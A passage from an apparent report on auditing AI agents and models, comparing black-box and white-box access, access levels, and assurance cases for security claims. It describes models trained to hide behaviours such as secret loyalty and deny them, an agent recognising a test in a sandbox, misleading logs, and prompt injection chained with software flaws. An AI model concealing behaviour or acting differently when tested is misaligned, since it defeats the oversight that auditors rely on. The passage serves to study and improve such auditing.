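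With access to a model's weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input will move the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also attack its internal representations directly, or train it a little further to see whether a harmful ability is still present. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with these methods, and that people wrote some of the most effective attacks by hand. They still recommend using both approaches because each finds different kinds of failure. They also acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to analyse a large model thoroughly enough to give strong assurances.

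Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the best case for outside testing. They compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. Auditors can establish how a finished model behaves by querying it, but not from its training data, training methods or general design, because each of these can lead to many different models. Auditors can also reuse the same tests after the developer changes the internal design, and the developer does not have to reveal trade secrets.

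An agent's design document may describe a network restriction that somebody later switched off. If a request from the agent reached the reviewer's own server, the reviewer would know the document was wrong without having to trust the developer. Logs can mislead too, as METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated OpenAI's package-mirror incident.

Black-box results reflect an AI system's behaviour in practice only if the audited system is the one that customers use and behaves the same way for auditors as for everyone else. A vendor may give different accounts different settings, and an agent may recognise a test, as OpenClaw did in AISI's sandbox. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice.

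Outside testers are also in a similar position to many attackers, who have no access to the vendor's code either, so a successful outside attack is convincing evidence of danger. A failed attack is less reassuring, because attackers may have more time and money than the reviewer. They can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed product. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

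The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum but accept that it is not always sufficient. It cannot, for example, reveal a developer's intentions or whether its staff followed good practice. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test in which the auditor first decides what to presume, a choice that can determine the verdict. If the auditor presumes that an agent is safe, ten failed attacks give no reason to change that view. If the auditor presumes that attacks succeed at least 1% of the time, the developer needs 299 independent failed attacks, with no successes, to overturn the presumption at the usual 5% level. A regulator that asks for a test without stating the presumption leaves that choice to someone else.

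*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the value of inside access. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
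|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied prompts for a black-box technique | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box method meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the white-box tools matched the best black-box ones, although some helped with models that were easier to audit. This was partly because the investigator did not always use a tool or recognise the useful part of its output. The best black-box tools also went beyond what most customers can do. One let the investigator write the beginning of the model's reply, and another removed the usual chat format.

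The result may also depend on how openly the models behaved. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar audit of models with planted biases, in which black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model stated its bias. A model that concealed its behaviour better would probably be harder to audit from outside.

Neither experiment tested a sandbox or a network restriction, so they do not settle the dispute for agents. But they show that extra access helps only if the reviewer can use it well.

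### Access between the extremes

Developers can offer many kinds of access without handing over everything. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their own analyses on a model through a controlled connection but cannot copy it. They might develop an analysis on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one.

Charnock and colleagues, in their work on dangerous capabilities, separate three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They define three levels and relate them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it exactly.

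| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the list of tools |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as non-public settings for tools and data access |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as the design of the agent's orchestration layer |

The information column matters more for most questions about an agent's boundaries. Time also matters. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

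The labels can mislead because fields define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count viewing a model's raw reasoning and switching off its safety filters as black-box access, although no ordinary customer can do either. Their grey-box level adds partial access to the model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means access to logs, prompts, tool-call records and orchestration settings, without the model's weights. The typical case is a company that runs an agent on another company's model. The second definition suits agent security better, since those records can show whether a filter or the model stopped a request. Reviewers should list the access they had instead of relying on a colour label.

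Outside and inside evidence are most useful together. In the earlier example, a test with two accounts could not by itself distinguish Design A from Design B, but the settings could show whether Ann and Ben have separate disks. Since the settings might be out of date, the test could check that the live product behaves as they indicate.

### Matching claims to evidence

An assurance case is a standard way for engineers to organise such evidence. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* explains that it breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives an argument for why the evidence supports each. The argument should state its assumptions, so a reader can see which conclusions fail if an assumption is false.

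Breaking up the claim that an agent is secure shows how demanding it is. Dijkstra noted that if each of *N* parts has probability *p* of being correct, the whole program is correct with probability of about *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose an agent has 20 boundaries, a failure of any one would cause serious harm, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the boundaries fail independently, the probability that all of them hold is

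0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

Real boundaries can overlap, so that an attacker has to break several. They can also fail together, as when CAISI combined a prompt injection with two software flaws that had seemed harmless by themselves. The argument therefore has to cover combinations as well as separate test results.

The table gives the least evidence that would reasonably support some common claims.

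| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This component exists | A file, process or response that the reviewer recorded directly | What the component does and whether it enforces anything |
| This path is denied today | A system error from a program that verifiably ran, with the date, product mode and account settings | Other routes to the same data, and tomorrow's version |
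| This boundary fails | One breach that the reviewer can reproduce | How often it fails and whether the vendor has since fixed it |
| This attack works less than 1% of the time | At least 299 independent failures against one version, at 95% confidence | Different attacks and attackers who adapt |
| The sandbox isolates users | Failed attempts to cross between two accounts in both directions, plus the code and settings that separate them on the live service | Undiscovered flaws in the isolation software and in services the sandboxes share |
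| The agent is secure | No set of tests is enough. A narrower claim needs a stated threat model, evidence for every boundary in it, tests of combined attacks, and new checks after each change | Attackers and failures outside the threat model |
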